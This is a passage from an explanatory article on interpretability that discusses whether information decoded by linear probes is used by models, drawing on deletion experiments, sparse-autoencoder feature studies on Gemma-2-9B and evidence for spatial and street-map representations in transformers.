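To remove more of it, Jiang deleted one direction, fitted a new probe, deleted that probe's direction, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. The performance drop is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost, so a fall from 100% to 52% is a drop of 0.96 when chance is 50%.

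| Odd/even and permutation tasks | Cost to the model |
|---|---|
| One probe direction deleted | 0 to 0.05 |
| All directions found by repeated probing | 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten cases |
| The same number of random directions | 0 to 0.04 |

A near-zero drop in performance after deleting one direction therefore did not show that the model could do without the information. On the bracket task, by contrast, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by about a third, although a new probe still worked perfectly. Jiang concludes that a large drop does not establish necessity either. The drop still shows that the later layers relied on that direction, because deleting other directions with similar variance had almost no effect.

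The results of the repeated deletions are less surprising than they look in the table. In most cases, Jiang deleted directions from the last layer before the output, and the probe was trained to predict the answer the model had to give. If no linear decoder can recover the answer from that layer, a simple output layer probably can't either. But one network performed just as well after linear probes could no longer decode the answer, so it must have kept the information in a nonlinear form.

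Removing information from larger models is harder. In fine-tuned versions of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, deleting 256 directions lowered scores on the odd/even task by 0.71 and 0.89, respectively, while deleting random directions lowered them by less than 0.03. The deletion was usually incomplete, since only 4 of 16 combinations of model, task and random seed reached chance.

### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

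Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They used a probe that reads Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activity to distinguish true statements from false ones. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False", and to answer incorrectly. They split one layer's activity into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activity as a sum of a few active features.

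The researchers ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common. The researchers then lengthened both lists to find 16 shared features, and deleted either those or 16 others.

When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the shared features, 13% of the answers changed. Deleting 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. The probe's own output shifted more when they deleted the probe-only features (0.24) than when they deleted the shared ones (0.05). When they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap in changed answers was smaller, at 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

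The team chose the shared features partly for their estimated influence on the answer, which gave these features some advantage. But estimated influence alone was a poor predictor of which features would change answers, since the features with the highest estimates changed only 5.4% of them. The comparisons below use 16 features each, except for the first row.

| What the team deleted | Answers changed |
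|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| Features chosen by probe weight and activity | 17.6% |
| Shared features | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The second row matters because its features came from the probe and the model's activity, without using the model's answers. A feature's contribution depends on both its weight and its activity, so a feature with a large weight contributes nothing while it is inactive, and a strongly active feature can matter even if its weight is small. Combined with activity, the probe was therefore a good guide to what the model used. The study shows that a probe's weights alone are not enough to identify what the model uses, which is a narrower result than its title suggests.

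Most of the changes were from "True" to "False", and the answers did not become more accurate. The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True". Tiwari and colleagues mainly studied one layer of one model, so the percentages may not apply to other layers or models.

### Do language models use spatial information?

Several groups have intervened on spatial information in language models. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) altered spatial representations in two smaller models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. This affected both next-word prediction and performance on a task that required geographical information. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used a probe to find three spatial directions in a model's activity. Moving the representations of objects along these directions changed the model's answers about relations such as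 "above" and "left of", in all 100 trials for each of those two relations. This is good evidence that the model uses information about how objects are arranged in a description, but it is not evidence that it uses information about world geography.

De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, regard probing as only preliminary evidence. They gave Gemma 2 2B sentences placing a British town a stated distance from a city, then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a sentence that said "near". This had the strongest effect in early layers, at the number's last token. The model evidently used the stated distance, but the experiment did not test whether it had a map of Britain.

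Other results from 2026 are mixed. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found spatial codes that depend on the task and have little connection to the model's decisions. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped hidden states for locations in London and Los Angeles without fitting a decoder to coordinates, so any geographical order had to come from the model's activity. Some of the groups were too coarse to divide the cities into coherent regions.

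The most detailed evidence comes from a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan's streets. Vafa and colleagues had concluded from its routes that it was far from having learned the street map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a direction in the model's internal activity for each of 4,516 intersections. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from this activity, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the current location was that intersection.

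Beckmann and colleagues then changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model's next move reached the goal from the new position in at least one trial. This criterion is lenient, but other interventions also support the conclusion that the model uses its map. When they deleted a separate code for the direction of the destination, the model still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant goals. Most of its illegal turns came from confusing one intersection with another, so its poor routes did not show that the map itself was poor.

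The interventions changed the model's codes for intersections, not codes for latitude and longitude. Intersections with the same legal turns tended to have similar codes, and closeness on the map had a weaker effect on similarity. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found organisation both by position and by available moves in models trained on small grids. One model had x and y coordinates that a linear probe could read, while another grouped corners, edges and central squares by the moves available there. A researcher who fitted only a coordinate probe could miss the grouping by moves, even if the model relied on it to choose where to go.
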